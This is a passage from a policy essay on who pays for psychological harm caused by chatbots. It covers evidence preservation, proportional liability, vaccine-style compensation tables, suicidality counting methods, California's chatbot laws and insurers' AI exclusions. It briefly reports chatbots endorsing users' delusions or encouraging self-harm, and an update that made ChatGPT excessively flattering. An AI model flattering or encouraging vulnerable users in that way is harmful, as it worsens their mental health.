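A chat log is useful only if someone keeps it. OpenAI has usually deleted a conversation within about 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have destroyed, and OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. A company that expects a lawsuit must normally preserve the relevant evidence, and American judges can penalise one that does not. For a chatbot, that evidence includes the model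 version and anything the software had stored about the user, because both can affect how it replies to a message.

Claimants have to give up some privacy to provide this evidence. Conversations with a chatbot do not have the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer or therapist, and anyone who sues over their mental state makes it an issue in the case. A judge can limit disclosure to certain months, seal the records or have a neutral reviewer read them first. Even with those protections, our user would be giving a company's lawyers a year of her most intimate conversations, including whatever she had typed about her friends, which many people with good claims would rather not do.

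### Paying for a share of the harm

The more-likely-than-not standard produces odd results when a company harms random members of a larger group. At a relative risk of 1.5, all 375 psychotic patients in the earlier example lose their cases, although the chatbot made 125 of them ill. At a relative risk of 3, all 750 patients win, although 250 would have been ill anyway.

Under proportional liability, the company would pay every patient a share equal to the probability of causation. Suppose each full claim is worth $300,000, and researchers revise the relative risk from 1.9 to 2.1:

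| Rule | Cost at a relative risk of 1.9 | Cost at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | 525 × $300,000 = $157.5 million |
| Proportional | 225 × $300,000 = $67.5 million | 275 × $300,000 = $82.5 million |

An insurer could cope with the second row much more easily than the first, where a small change in the scientific evidence makes every claim succeed at once.

In some medical cases, courts award damages in proportion to the patient's lost chance of survival. In Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a stomach cancer when the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages for the death. The House of Lords rejected this approach in another delayed cancer diagnosis case, Gregg v Scott (2005).

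Proportional awards overpay people whom the chatbot did not harm and underpay those it did. Setting them also requires knowing the relative risk. At a relative risk of 1.1, each patient would get about $27,000 of a $300,000 claim, and the lawyers and experts could easily cost more.

Market-share liability addresses a different problem, which is not knowing whose product caused the harm. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women whose mothers had taken a pregnancy drug called DES could not tell which of many companies had made the pills. California's supreme court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its market share. Chatbot users rarely need this, because an account identifies the company. For people who used several chatbots, the logs would record the hours spent on each, and a jury could divide responsibility as K.G.M.'s jurors did between Meta and YouTube.

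### Presumptions and no-fault funds

Legislators can also relieve claimants of proving causation. The European directive's presumptions do this in court. In 2016, Ontario did it for workers' compensation by treating post-traumatic stress disorder in police officers, firefighters and paramedics as work-related unless somebody shows otherwise. That rule is fairly safe because the diagnosis requires a traumatic event, and people in those jobs often experience them. It would be harder to justify for depression or psychosis, which can be diagnosed without identifying a particular cause.

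Some compensation schemes for radiation workers estimate the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer, because doctors can't distinguish such a cancer from any other. Officials base the estimate on the worker's dose, age and type of cancer. The US National Institutes of Health first published such estimates in 1985, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*. In Germany, the software tool *ProZES* helps experts judge whether work was the predominant cause. The American scheme for nuclear weapons workers uses the top of the plausible range to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. All of these schemes rely on decades of data about dose and cancer.

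The best-known no-fault fund is the US vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven manufacturers out of the market. People with a vaccine injury must generally apply to the programme before suing. An official table lists the injuries covered for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must begin. For example, someone who develops Guillain-Barré syndrome between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The government can still defeat the claim by proving another cause. People whose injury is not on the table can also apply, but they have to prove causation.

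Vaccine buyers pay for the fund through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings, but caps compensation for pain, suffering and emotional distress at $250,000. Congress has never raised the cap, which would be about $750,000 today if it had kept up with inflation.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a compensation fund for people who had suffered "physical harm or death", so it does not compensate people whose only condition is post-traumatic stress disorder. A separate federal health programme does treat survivors and rescue workers for that disorder and for depression, and it requires only fairly weak proof of causation. A doctor there must find that the attacks were substantially likely to be a significant factor in causing or worsening the condition.

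### What a table for chatbots would list

A chatbot table would need a condition, a minimum exposure, a period for onset and a list of exclusions. Since nearly everybody uses chatbots, it would also have to specify what the chatbot did. Possible entries might look like this:

| Harm | Possible entry | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Death or hospital treatment for self-harm within a set number of days of a conversation in which the user stated an intention and the chatbot encouraged it | How often people who send such messages and get a safe reply harm themselves |
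| Delusion or mania | A first diagnosis, after weeks in which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the belief, with no earlier symptoms | The usual time to onset, and the background rate among heavy users |
| Dependence and distress | A year of heavy use with a clinician's finding of serious impairment | An accepted threshold, and proof that the use caused the impairment |
| Harmful advice | An injury that medicine recognises as a result of the advised act, within the usual period | How often people would have done the same thing anyway |

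Harmful advice comes closest to a vaccine entry because doctors often know already how soon the injury tends to follow the act.

The table's wording would greatly affect its cost. Suppose it paid $250,000 for any first psychosis in a user. ChatGPT's users would have about 225,000 such cases each year anyway, so the payments would total $56 billion, or about $62 per user, even if the chatbot harmed nobody. If a requirement about the log excluded 99% of those cases, the cost would fall to $562 million, or about 62 cents per user. The 99% is invented, and no public data would let an official choose a better figure.

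A fund would pay applicants less than a successful lawsuit, but sooner, and without a jury or a fight over whether ChatGPT is a product. Families could still collect if the company went bankrupt. Officials would also see every application, which could eventually provide the evidence for a better table.

The vaccine programme is a poor model in other respects, though. Congress was protecting the supply of vaccines that states require children to have, whereas nobody has to use a companion app. A vaccine's formula can stay the same for decades, but a company may replace its chatbot within months, before researchers have finished studying the old one. A flat levy would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one, so the rate would have to be higher for companies with worse safety records. Barring claimants from court would also end the lawsuits that are now revealing internal safety tests.

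A claimant who had read the rules could type the chat messages needed to qualify, whereas nobody can give themselves Guillain-Barré syndrome to match the vaccine injury table. Requiring a hospital diagnosis would prevent most false claims of crisis or psychosis, and a company that deleted its logs could lose the right to dispute a claim. Neither safeguard would help much with dependence, because claimants control their hours of use and describe their own impairment.

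## Who counts the cases, and what would usable loss data look like?

A compensation table for chatbots would need to be based on how many users fell ill, after how much use, and how many comparable users did not, but nobody has made these counts. Drug regulators have had to make such counts for suicidal thoughts, which don't show up in a blood test or a scan. The warning on antidepressants came 14 years after the first case reports, and researchers still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

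### How regulators counted suicidal thoughts

In 1990 the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and two colleagues described six depressed patients who developed intense suicidal thoughts after starting fluoxetine (Prozac). Depression causes such thoughts too, so six patients couldn't show whether the drug had added anything. In 1991 advisers to the FDA, the US drug regulator, found no credible evidence that it had. Psychiatrists now have the same difficulty telling whether ChatGPT contributed to a patient's psychosis when the patient has a long history of using it.

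In 2003, the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine reported that children and teenagers taking the drug in clinical trials had more possible suicide-related events than those not taking it. The company had originally filed some of these events under "emotional lability", a label that could also describe a crying fit. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*, by the FDA scientists Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006), explains how the agency then counted such events across nine drugs.

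The FDA asked the manufacturers to search their trial records for word fragments such as "suic", "overdos" and "hang". The staff who searched did not know which patients had taken the drug. One fragment, "gas", also matches "gastritis", so the search was bound to produce false alarms. The search found 427 possible events.

Ten specialists in youth suicide then read a summary of each event, again without knowing who had taken the drug. They sorted the events into suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury with unknown intent, and injuries with too little information to classify. They set aside 260 events as unrelated to suicide and another 11 as self-injury without suicidal intent. The FDA counted each patient once, by their most serious event, and ignored anything that happened outside the trial period. After it added a government-funded trial, its count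 was 120 of the 4,582 patients in 24 trials. None had died by suicide.

The risk was 1.95 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a plausible range of 1.28 to 2.98. Only one of the 24 trials showed a statistically significant increase on its own, so the FDA could not have detected the problem reliably without pooling the trials.

The FDA summarised the result as a 4% risk on the drugs and 2% on placebo. Adding up the counts that Hammad and colleagues give for each trial shows how much these figures depend on the definition:

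| Events counted | On a drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, preparations and suicidal thoughts | 61 of 2,414 (2.5%) | 26 of 2,073 (1.3%) |
| The same, plus the two unclear categories | 85 of 2,414 (3.5%) | 32 of 2,073 (1.5%) |

The FDA's figures appear to be rounded from the second row. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, a critical review, cites another analysis that found 3% against 2%. The review also notes that such trials usually exclude suicidal patients, so the results may not apply to the people most at risk.

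The FDA had a second measure, because 17 of the trials used depression questionnaires that included a question about suicide. Scores on that question worsened no more on the drugs than on placebo. The questionnaires may have missed sudden crises, or patients on the drugs may have been more willing to mention suicidal thoughts. A chatbot study that used only one of these measures could easily reach a different conclusion from a study that used the other.

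The specialists' categories became a standard code, and in 2010 the FDA recommended that all psychiatric drug trials use an assessment that fits it, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments in children*. The Columbia scale fits the code. Researchers have also applied the code to emergency department notes, counting only the most severe category when a visit fits several (*Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*). Routine hospital codes are less complete. In the Australian state of Victoria, staff record intent only when there has been an injury (*Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*), so the intent data leave out people who arrive with suicidal thoughts but no injury.

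### The dispute over the warning

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressant labels. The advisory committee behind the warning was not unanimous. Prescriptions of the main class of antidepressants for children fell by about 10% in the following year (*Suicide in children and adolescents*, Contemporary Pediatrics, 2006).

If antidepressants prevent more suicides than they cause, a warning that discourages treatment could lead to more deaths. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* argues that this happened, and that suicides rose even as prescriptions and suicidal thinking fell. *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 article, defends the warning as justified by the evidence. The best-known study, by Christine Lu and colleagues in 2014, used records from 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use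 among adolescents was 31% below the earlier trend and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% above it, while suicides had not changed. Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts, but they are a weak substitute because some poisonings are accidents and many overdoses involve ordinary painkillers.

The FDA warned everyone at once, so researchers could only compare what happened with their estimate of what would have happened without the warning. Chatbot regulators are about to create the same problem. Starting in July 2027, California will limit how long minors can talk to companion chatbots. Without comparable counts of self-harm and hours of use from before then, nobody will be able to say much about whether the limits helped.

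### Why reports cannot give a rate

After a drug goes on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, which it collects in a database. Analysts look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, 40 of which mention suicidal thoughts, and 500,000 about other drugs, 5,000 of which do:

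proportional reporting ratio = (40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (5,000 ÷ 500,000) = 4

A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The ratio can mislead because an antidepressant attracts reports of suicidal thoughts even if it is harmless, since its users are depressed. News coverage also prompts people to report things they would otherwise have ignored. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium*, a study of FDA reports, describes its measure as the risk of *reporting* suicidality.

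Turning the 40 reports into a rate also requires knowing how many people took the drug and what share of cases were reported. If 10,000 people took it and half of the cases were reported, there were 80 cases, or 0.8% of users. If 10 million took it and one case in 100 was reported, the same 40 reports would mean 4,000 cases, or 0.04% of users.

Researchers can estimate how many patients take a drug from pharmacy and health insurance records, which also show when each patient started it. Only chatbot companies have the equivalent records for their users.

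Length of exposure matters too. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* reports an average suicide rate of 862 per 100,000 people a year in large pooled analyses of trials, 66 times the rate in the general population. It attributes such high figures to researchers scaling up results from short trials to a full year. People often enter a trial when they are at their worst, and many probably turn to a companion app at a similar moment, so the rate of harm in their first month of use would be a poor guide to the next eleven months.

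### What California will collect

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to have a protocol for handling suicidal messages, including referring users to a crisis service. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to any business that offers a companion chatbot, even if another company built the software.

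From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must contain the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the company's protocols. It may contain nothing else, so a company cannot include its number of users.

Without that number, referral counts will be nearly useless for comparing companies. If one app reports 20,000 referrals and another 200,000, the second may have more users in trouble, more users overall, a more sensitive detector, or a few people who trigger it every night. A company that improves its detector will look more dangerous than it did the year before. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits and annual reports on suicide-related interactions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

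The law also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Someone who can prove a small injury therefore doesn't have to prove what it was worth. The cost to a company would depend on how courts count violations. If 5,000 injured users each prove one violation, the minimum damages are $5 million, but if a court counts ten conversations per user as separate violations, they are $50 million.

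In September 2026 the governor signed a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It protects children under 18. The law's text (CalMatters, 2026) requires companies to let outsiders report incidents to them from July 2027. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. By 2028 the state's attorney general must open a consumer complaint system. That system will have the same weakness as the drug reports unless somebody also counts the users.

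Under Adam's Law, children can sue for serious emotional distress without a diagnosis. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. A teenager with the same history as the 26-year-old companion app user in earlier sections might therefore have a claim that the older user lacks, and such cases could produce the first public awards for dependence.

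The July version of the bill would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law instead keeps the full audit reports confidential and requires companies to publish only a high-level summary. Companies have until 1 January 2029 to complete a first audit, and those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most makers of companion apps.

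### Rules elsewhere

Other American states, including Utah, New York and Maine, have passed or considered chatbot laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025). Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but such laws mainly target catastrophes and probably would not cover one user's breakdown. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure the harm their companion chatbots do to children. That inquiry may reveal how the companies count cases, but it will not provide data regularly.

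The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health. A companion app would not normally be a high-risk system, but the Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under a code of practice that OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, harm to health can be mental as well as physical, and providers have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm to health. A ChatGPT user's psychosis could therefore qualify if OpenAI learned of it and established that its model was involved. The maker of a small companion app built on another company's model has no such duty, and the reports go to officials, so an insurer would not see them.

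A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device in the United States, and its maker must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which publishes them. This duty depends on what the maker says the product is for, so an app sold as a friend is exempt even if thousands of people use it as a therapist. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health, so insurers could learn very little from these reports about the chatbots people were using.

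Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely mainly on news stories. They usually include a teenager's suicide that leads to a lawsuit, but hardly ever a person's year of dependence on a chatbot. Their totals may rise only because journalists have become more interested.

### A federal database

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has proposed an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that no insurer can collect enough loss data alone. A July 2026 report whose 37 authors included insurance brokers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also recommended a database.

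Under the proposal, companies could submit routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some protection from penalties. This is modeled on an aviation scheme that NASA has run since 1976, to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of near-miss reports every year. A new law would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

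The aviation model doesn't fit psychological harm very well. A pilot knows immediately when two planes come too close, but a chatbot company may first hear of a suicide from the family's lawyer. Aviation also has separate counts of flights, so analysts can work out how common a reported problem is. And since a companion app is not healthcare, many of the worst cases would fall under the voluntary track unless Congress defined the compulsory track more broadly.

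CSIS also wants to keep submitted reports out of lawsuits, so that companies report honestly. That is reasonable for near misses, but if the protection extended to the chat logs behind a report, a family could lose its best evidence. The law would need to protect the report but not the underlying records.

### What one usable record would contain

The table below shows a record that both courts and insurers could use, filled in for a fictional man who had a manic episode.

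| Item | Example | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 310 hours in the 90 days before the first symptoms, with the model version, memory on and voice off | The chatbot company, until it deletes the logs |
| Event, in a standard code | Manic episode with psychotic symptoms, diagnosed in an interview | A hospital or clinician, if he saw one |
| Severity | 18 days in hospital, and a score for daily functioning | The hospital has the days, but usually nobody has the score |
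| Prior condition | One earlier episode of depression | His doctors, and perhaps only the man himself |
| Outcome | Back at work part-time after six months | His doctors, if he keeps seeing them |
| Amount paid | $85,000 to him and $140,000 in legal costs | The company, the lawyers and any insurer, usually in confidence |
| Matching users | 42,000 people with at least 200 hours on the same version over the same 90 days | Only the chatbot company |

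The standard code would differ between the four kinds of harm. The Columbia categories suit an acute crisis, and ordinary psychiatric diagnoses suit delusions and mania, with an extra field for chatbot involvement. Medical codes work for physical injuries caused by harmful advice if the record includes the advice and what the person did with it. Dependence has no accepted code, so the record would have to use hours of use and a functioning score.

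Whoever classifies the event should do so before seeing the chat log, because a psychiatrist who has read 300 hours of flattering chat may be quicker to diagnose mania. The suicide specialists likewise did not know who had taken an antidepressant. The data should also include claims that end without payment, because an average based only on paid claims would be too high.

The last row is as important as the others, because the choice of exposure base can change the apparent risk enormously. Suppose an app has a million users, and 60 of them go to hospital for self-harm in a year:

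| Users | Number | Hours each per year | Cases | Cases per 100,000 users | Cases per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 50,000 | 500 | 40 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Light | 950,000 | 20 | 20 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Heavy users are 38 times as likely to be harmed as light users, but their risk per hour of use is only about 1.5 times as high. An insurer that charged per user would lose money on an app with mostly heavy users. Neither column shows which harms the app caused. To investigate that, researchers would also need to know how many of the million users had a prior condition.

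Assembling a record of one case means linking a company's logs to a hospital's notes and a lawyer's settlement file. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a company's usage data does not show what eventually happened to the user. Claimants could consent to the link when they make a claim, and a public health agency could match the files and remove the names. But the records would leave out people who never claim, probably including most of those whose harm is dependence.

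The count of matching users raises far fewer privacy problems, because a company could publish the number of users in each range of hours of use, by model version and age group, without identifying anyone. To collect this count, California would only have to amend the annual report that companies must file from July 2027, which currently has no field for it.

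## Why are insurers excluding this risk, and what have they insured like it?

Accurate counts of users and cases are little use to an insurer whose policy does not cover the harm. Most businesses insure against injuring other people through a commercial general liability policy, which pays for "bodily injury" caused by an "occurrence". Insurers wrote those terms for accidents such as slips on wet floors, and the terms fit poorly when someone becomes psychotic or dependent after months of conversation with a chatbot.

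### Whether a mental illness is a bodily injury

Standard policies define bodily injury to include "sickness or disease". American courts disagree about whether that covers mental suffering alone. In Lavanant v. General Accident (1992), an apartment ceiling collapsed and frightened the tenants without physically injuring them. New York's highest court made the landlords' insurer cover the claim, because an ordinary reader could take "sickness" to include mental anguish. In Trinity Universal v. Cowan (1997), a photo lab clerk had made extra prints of a customer's revealing pictures and shown them to his friends. The Texas supreme court held that the customer's anguish was not a bodily injury, since she had not alleged physical symptoms.

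Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (2025) predicts more disagreement in court over psychosis than over suicide or self-harm. A claim is more likely to be covered if the claimant has a diagnosis, has received treatment, or has lost sleep and weight.

Whether the policy covers a harm is a separate question from whether the claimant can sue over it. For example, a child could win a claim for distress under California's Adam's Law, and the company's insurer could still refuse to pay because distress is not a bodily injury.

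### Whether a design choice is an accident

In insurance, an "occurrence" is an accident, and the term has caused Meta more trouble than "bodily injury". About 3,400 individuals, 1,700 school districts and local governments, and 43 states had sued Meta over social media when its insurers asked a court to rule that they did not have to pay its lawyers. Under California law, an insurer must defend a customer if there is any possibility that the policy covers the claim, even if the claim later fails.

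In February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court sided with the insurers in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*, applying a two-step test from California law. He first asked whether the lawsuits alleged anything except deliberate conduct, and found that they did not, because the claimants said Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement. He reached this finding even though Meta had not meant to hurt anybody and some claimants called the design negligent. To count as an accident, the conduct would have to resemble a misprint in an advertisement or a slip of a chainsaw.

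Rennie's second question was whether something independent and unforeseen had come between the design and the harm. Meta pointed to harmful posts by other users, but he replied that the platforms were built to circulate such posts.

A month later, the Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in K.G.M.'s case, and Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. He refused, reasoning that a company can be negligent without having had an accident in the insurance sense (Delaware Superior Court, *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports that Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June.

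The ruling concerns the cost of lawyers and leaves open whether the insurers must pay any damages. Lawyers on the policyholders' side have criticized it. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), one lawyer accuses Delaware's courts of "hollowing out" the duty to defend. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the decision potentially troubling for policyholders. The critics have a point, because companies design almost every product on purpose. In 1959 California's supreme court treated the unexpected failure of some doors as an accident, even though the seller had sold them deliberately. Rennie considered that, since a 2009 decision, unintended harm is no longer enough by itself to make something an accident.

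A chatbot company could argue, as Meta could not, that its product's behavior was an unwanted side effect of training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI released the update on purpose but did not intend the flattery. A court might compare that to the chainsaw slipping. Or it might follow another of Rennie's examples, in which a landowner had trees cut down because she mistakenly believed they were hers. That was not an accident, because the contractors cut exactly the trees she had told them to cut.

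Policies also exclude harm that the company expected or intended. In some states the test is what a reasonable company would have expected. Law360 suggests this could be a problem for apps aimed at children or people in mental health treatment. Rennie cites a contractor who laid carpet tiles despite knowing that the floor might be damp. A court held that the damage was not an accident, even though the contractor had underestimated the risk. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would struggle to argue that it did not know such people used ChatGPT, but it could still say that it did not expect ChatGPT to make them worse.

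The best way for claimants to win against a chatbot company is to show that it chose engagement over safety, but the more convincingly they show this, the less likely its insurer is to pay. That hardly matters if the defendant is Google, which can pay damages itself. If the defendant is a small companion app maker with few assets, the claimants' lawyers might do better to stress a mistake, such as a safety filter that somebody accidentally switched off.

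| Harm | Is it a bodily injury? | The insurer's next objection |
|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Yes, if the person died or was physically hurt | The company designed the chatbot deliberately |
| Delusion or mania | Depends on the state, and a diagnosis helps | The same, or that the company expected the harm because it knew the user was vulnerable |
| Dependence and distress | Usually not | The company wanted people to keep talking |
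| Harmful advice | Yes for physical injury, doubtful for worsened depression | The policy excludes professional services |

The professional services exclusion stops a general policy from paying for mistakes in medical, legal or similar work. In Beazley v. ACE American (2018), a federal appeals court applied such an exclusion in a case that arose from computer failures at the Nasdaq stock exchange. According to Law360, the case means that a machine's failure can count as a professional service. That reading would weaken an argument a company might make, that the exclusion doesn't apply to a chatbot because a chatbot is not a professional.

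### Exclusions and specialist policies

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By September, the exclusions were already on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Courts often read that phrase to include loose connections, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

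State regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, so the 80% figure does not measure the share of businesses that have lost cover. Saini reported that John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

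Policies that do not mention AI are also a problem, because the insurer and the policyholder can each interpret the omission in their own favour. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over several types of policy.

The simplest reason for the exclusions is that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses, as EconoFact explains. An insurer whose customers are mostly restaurants and builders also loses little business by excluding the risk, since few of them would switch insurers over chatbot coverage.

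OpenAI has bought special cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal (2025) repeated a Financial Times report that put it at up to $300 million, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. If the $300 million is right and all of it were available for psychological injury, it would pay for 100 compensatory awards the size of K.G.M.'s $3 million. Lawyers' fees would reduce that number if they came out of the same limit, as they do in many specialist policies.

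Smaller companies can buy specialist AI policies, but CSIS puts the highest limits at about $25 million to $50 million per customer, enough for 8 to 16 such awards. These policies probably would not pay for psychological injury at all. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, describes several of them. Munich Re pays for financial losses when an AI system fails. Armilla covers legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or underperforms, and the Chinese insurer PICC covers copyright infringement and reputational damage. None of the descriptions mentions psychological injury.

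Jia and colleagues also reproduce a chart by the insurance broker Aon that shows which ordinary policies cover which AI risks. Policies that cover technology companies' professional errors exclude bodily injury unless the customer negotiates to add it. General and product liability policies offer limited cover for bodily injury, but insurers are now removing generative AI from them. A chatbot maker sued over a suicide could therefore find that neither kind of policy covers the claim.

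### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often use nine criteria, published by Baruch Berliner in 1982, to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI as a whole and found the most serious problems with three: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and information asymmetry, where the customer knows much more than the insurer. CSIS, citing the same assessment, lists loss frequency instead of average loss. Applying the criteria to psychological harm gives a somewhat different result.

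1. Losses should be random. A dangerous answer about medicine is fairly random, because it depends on who asks what. Dependence is much less so, since a companion app's maker may be trying to produce something close to it.

2. The insurer must be able to survive the largest possible loss. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users won $100,000, the total would be $900 million, three times OpenAI's reported cover.

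3. The average loss should be moderate. Jia and colleagues had in mind events such as regulatory fines and mass misinformation. A single psychological injury is usually a moderate claim, and in England it would rarely exceed the £152,900 at the top of the guidelines unless the person lost a career. American juries are the main exception.

4. Losses should happen often enough to reveal a pattern. The 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in California are too few, and none has produced an award. Jia and colleagues expect enough losses from generative AI in the medium term.

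5. The insurer should know roughly what the customer knows. This is probably the worst failure, because the company holds the logs and the internal safety tests. In a survey of 600 people who help buy insurance for businesses, those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures were keener to buy cover, so an insurer may attract the worst risks. Once insured, a company may also take less care.

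6. The premium must cover the losses and still be affordable. OpenAI could afford a high premium. A companion app with 50,000 heavy users and hardly any revenue might not.

7. Customers must find the limits acceptable. A $50 million limit might satisfy a small app, but it would cover only a sliver of OpenAI's exposure.

8. The cover should be consistent with public policy. Few people would object to insuring a company against an honest mistake. Insurance for a company that knowingly exploits lonely teenagers would blunt the deterrent effect of a verdict, and California already forbids insurers to cover harm that a customer causes wilfully.

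9. The law must permit the cover, and be settled enough for insurers to know what they are covering. No general rule stops an insurer from covering psychological injury. But until courts decide whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its words are protected speech, an insurer can't know which claims it is agreeing to pay.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are matters of judgment. An insurer can still cover a risk that fails several of them if the premium is high enough and the coverage limit is low enough.

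### Why a bigger pool does not help

A formula shows how accumulation risk (many claims from one cause) spoils the usual benefit of a larger pool. Split each customer's loss for the year into the average for everyone, a shock that hits everyone in the same year, and individual luck. If individual luck has a variance of σ² and the shared shock a variance of τ² (variance is the square of the standard deviation), then for n customers:

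variance of the average loss = σ²/n + τ²

The first term shrinks as the insurer adds customers, because good and bad luck cancel out, but the second stays the same, because a faulty model update reaches every customer.

The ladder rental firm in the first section has an expected loss of $10 per customer. Its σ is about $707, because nearly all customers cost nothing and a few cost $50,000. Ladder accidents are independent, so τ is zero. Now take a chatbot with the same average loss and the same σ, but suppose that a bad update strikes in one year out of five. The expected loss is $20 per user in a bad year and $7.50 in the others. The average is still $10, because 0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × $7.50 = $10, but τ is now $5. The table shows how far the average loss per customer will typically be from $10:

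| Customers | Ladder rental | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $7.07 | $8.66 |
| 1 million | $0.71 | $5.05 |
| 100 million | $0.07 | $5.00 |

With 10,000 customers, the two risks look much alike. With 100 million, each insurer expects to pay $1 billion, give or take about $7 million for ladders and $500 million for chatbots. In a bad year the chatbot insurer pays $2 billion, so if it charged only the expected loss, it would have to find another $1 billion elsewhere.

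If the insurer divided its customers evenly among five chatbots with independent bad years, τ would fall from $5 to $5 ÷ √5, or about $2.24. But many companion apps run on a few companies' models, so an insurer covering 40 apps may have only three or four independent risks. CSIS warns that one model failure could cause thousands of related losses among separate policyholders, and suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents.

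The shared shock can also be legal. A verdict that encourages other claimants, or a study that raises the estimated relative risk above two, would affect every chatbot insurer at once, including one that had spread its business over five models.

τ probably differs between the four kinds of harm. Dangerous medical advice depends heavily on the individual user's question, although a model that gets a common drug dose wrong will give many people the same wrong answer. A flattering version of a model affects everybody who talks to it, so delusions are more likely to occur in many users around the same time. Distress at the withdrawal of a companion is the extreme case because every user loses it on the same day.

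### Insurers already pay for mental harm

Despite these exclusions, insurers have covered mental suffering for decades. American employers buy employment practices liability insurance, which pays when staff sue over discrimination, harassment or unfair dismissal. It covers awards for emotional distress, and the employee usually needs no diagnosis or physical symptom. Coverage depends on a "wrongful act" rather than an accident, so the argument that defeated Meta does not arise in the same way. An insurer that wanted to cover chatbot makers could copy this wording, though it would still have to exclude wilful harm.

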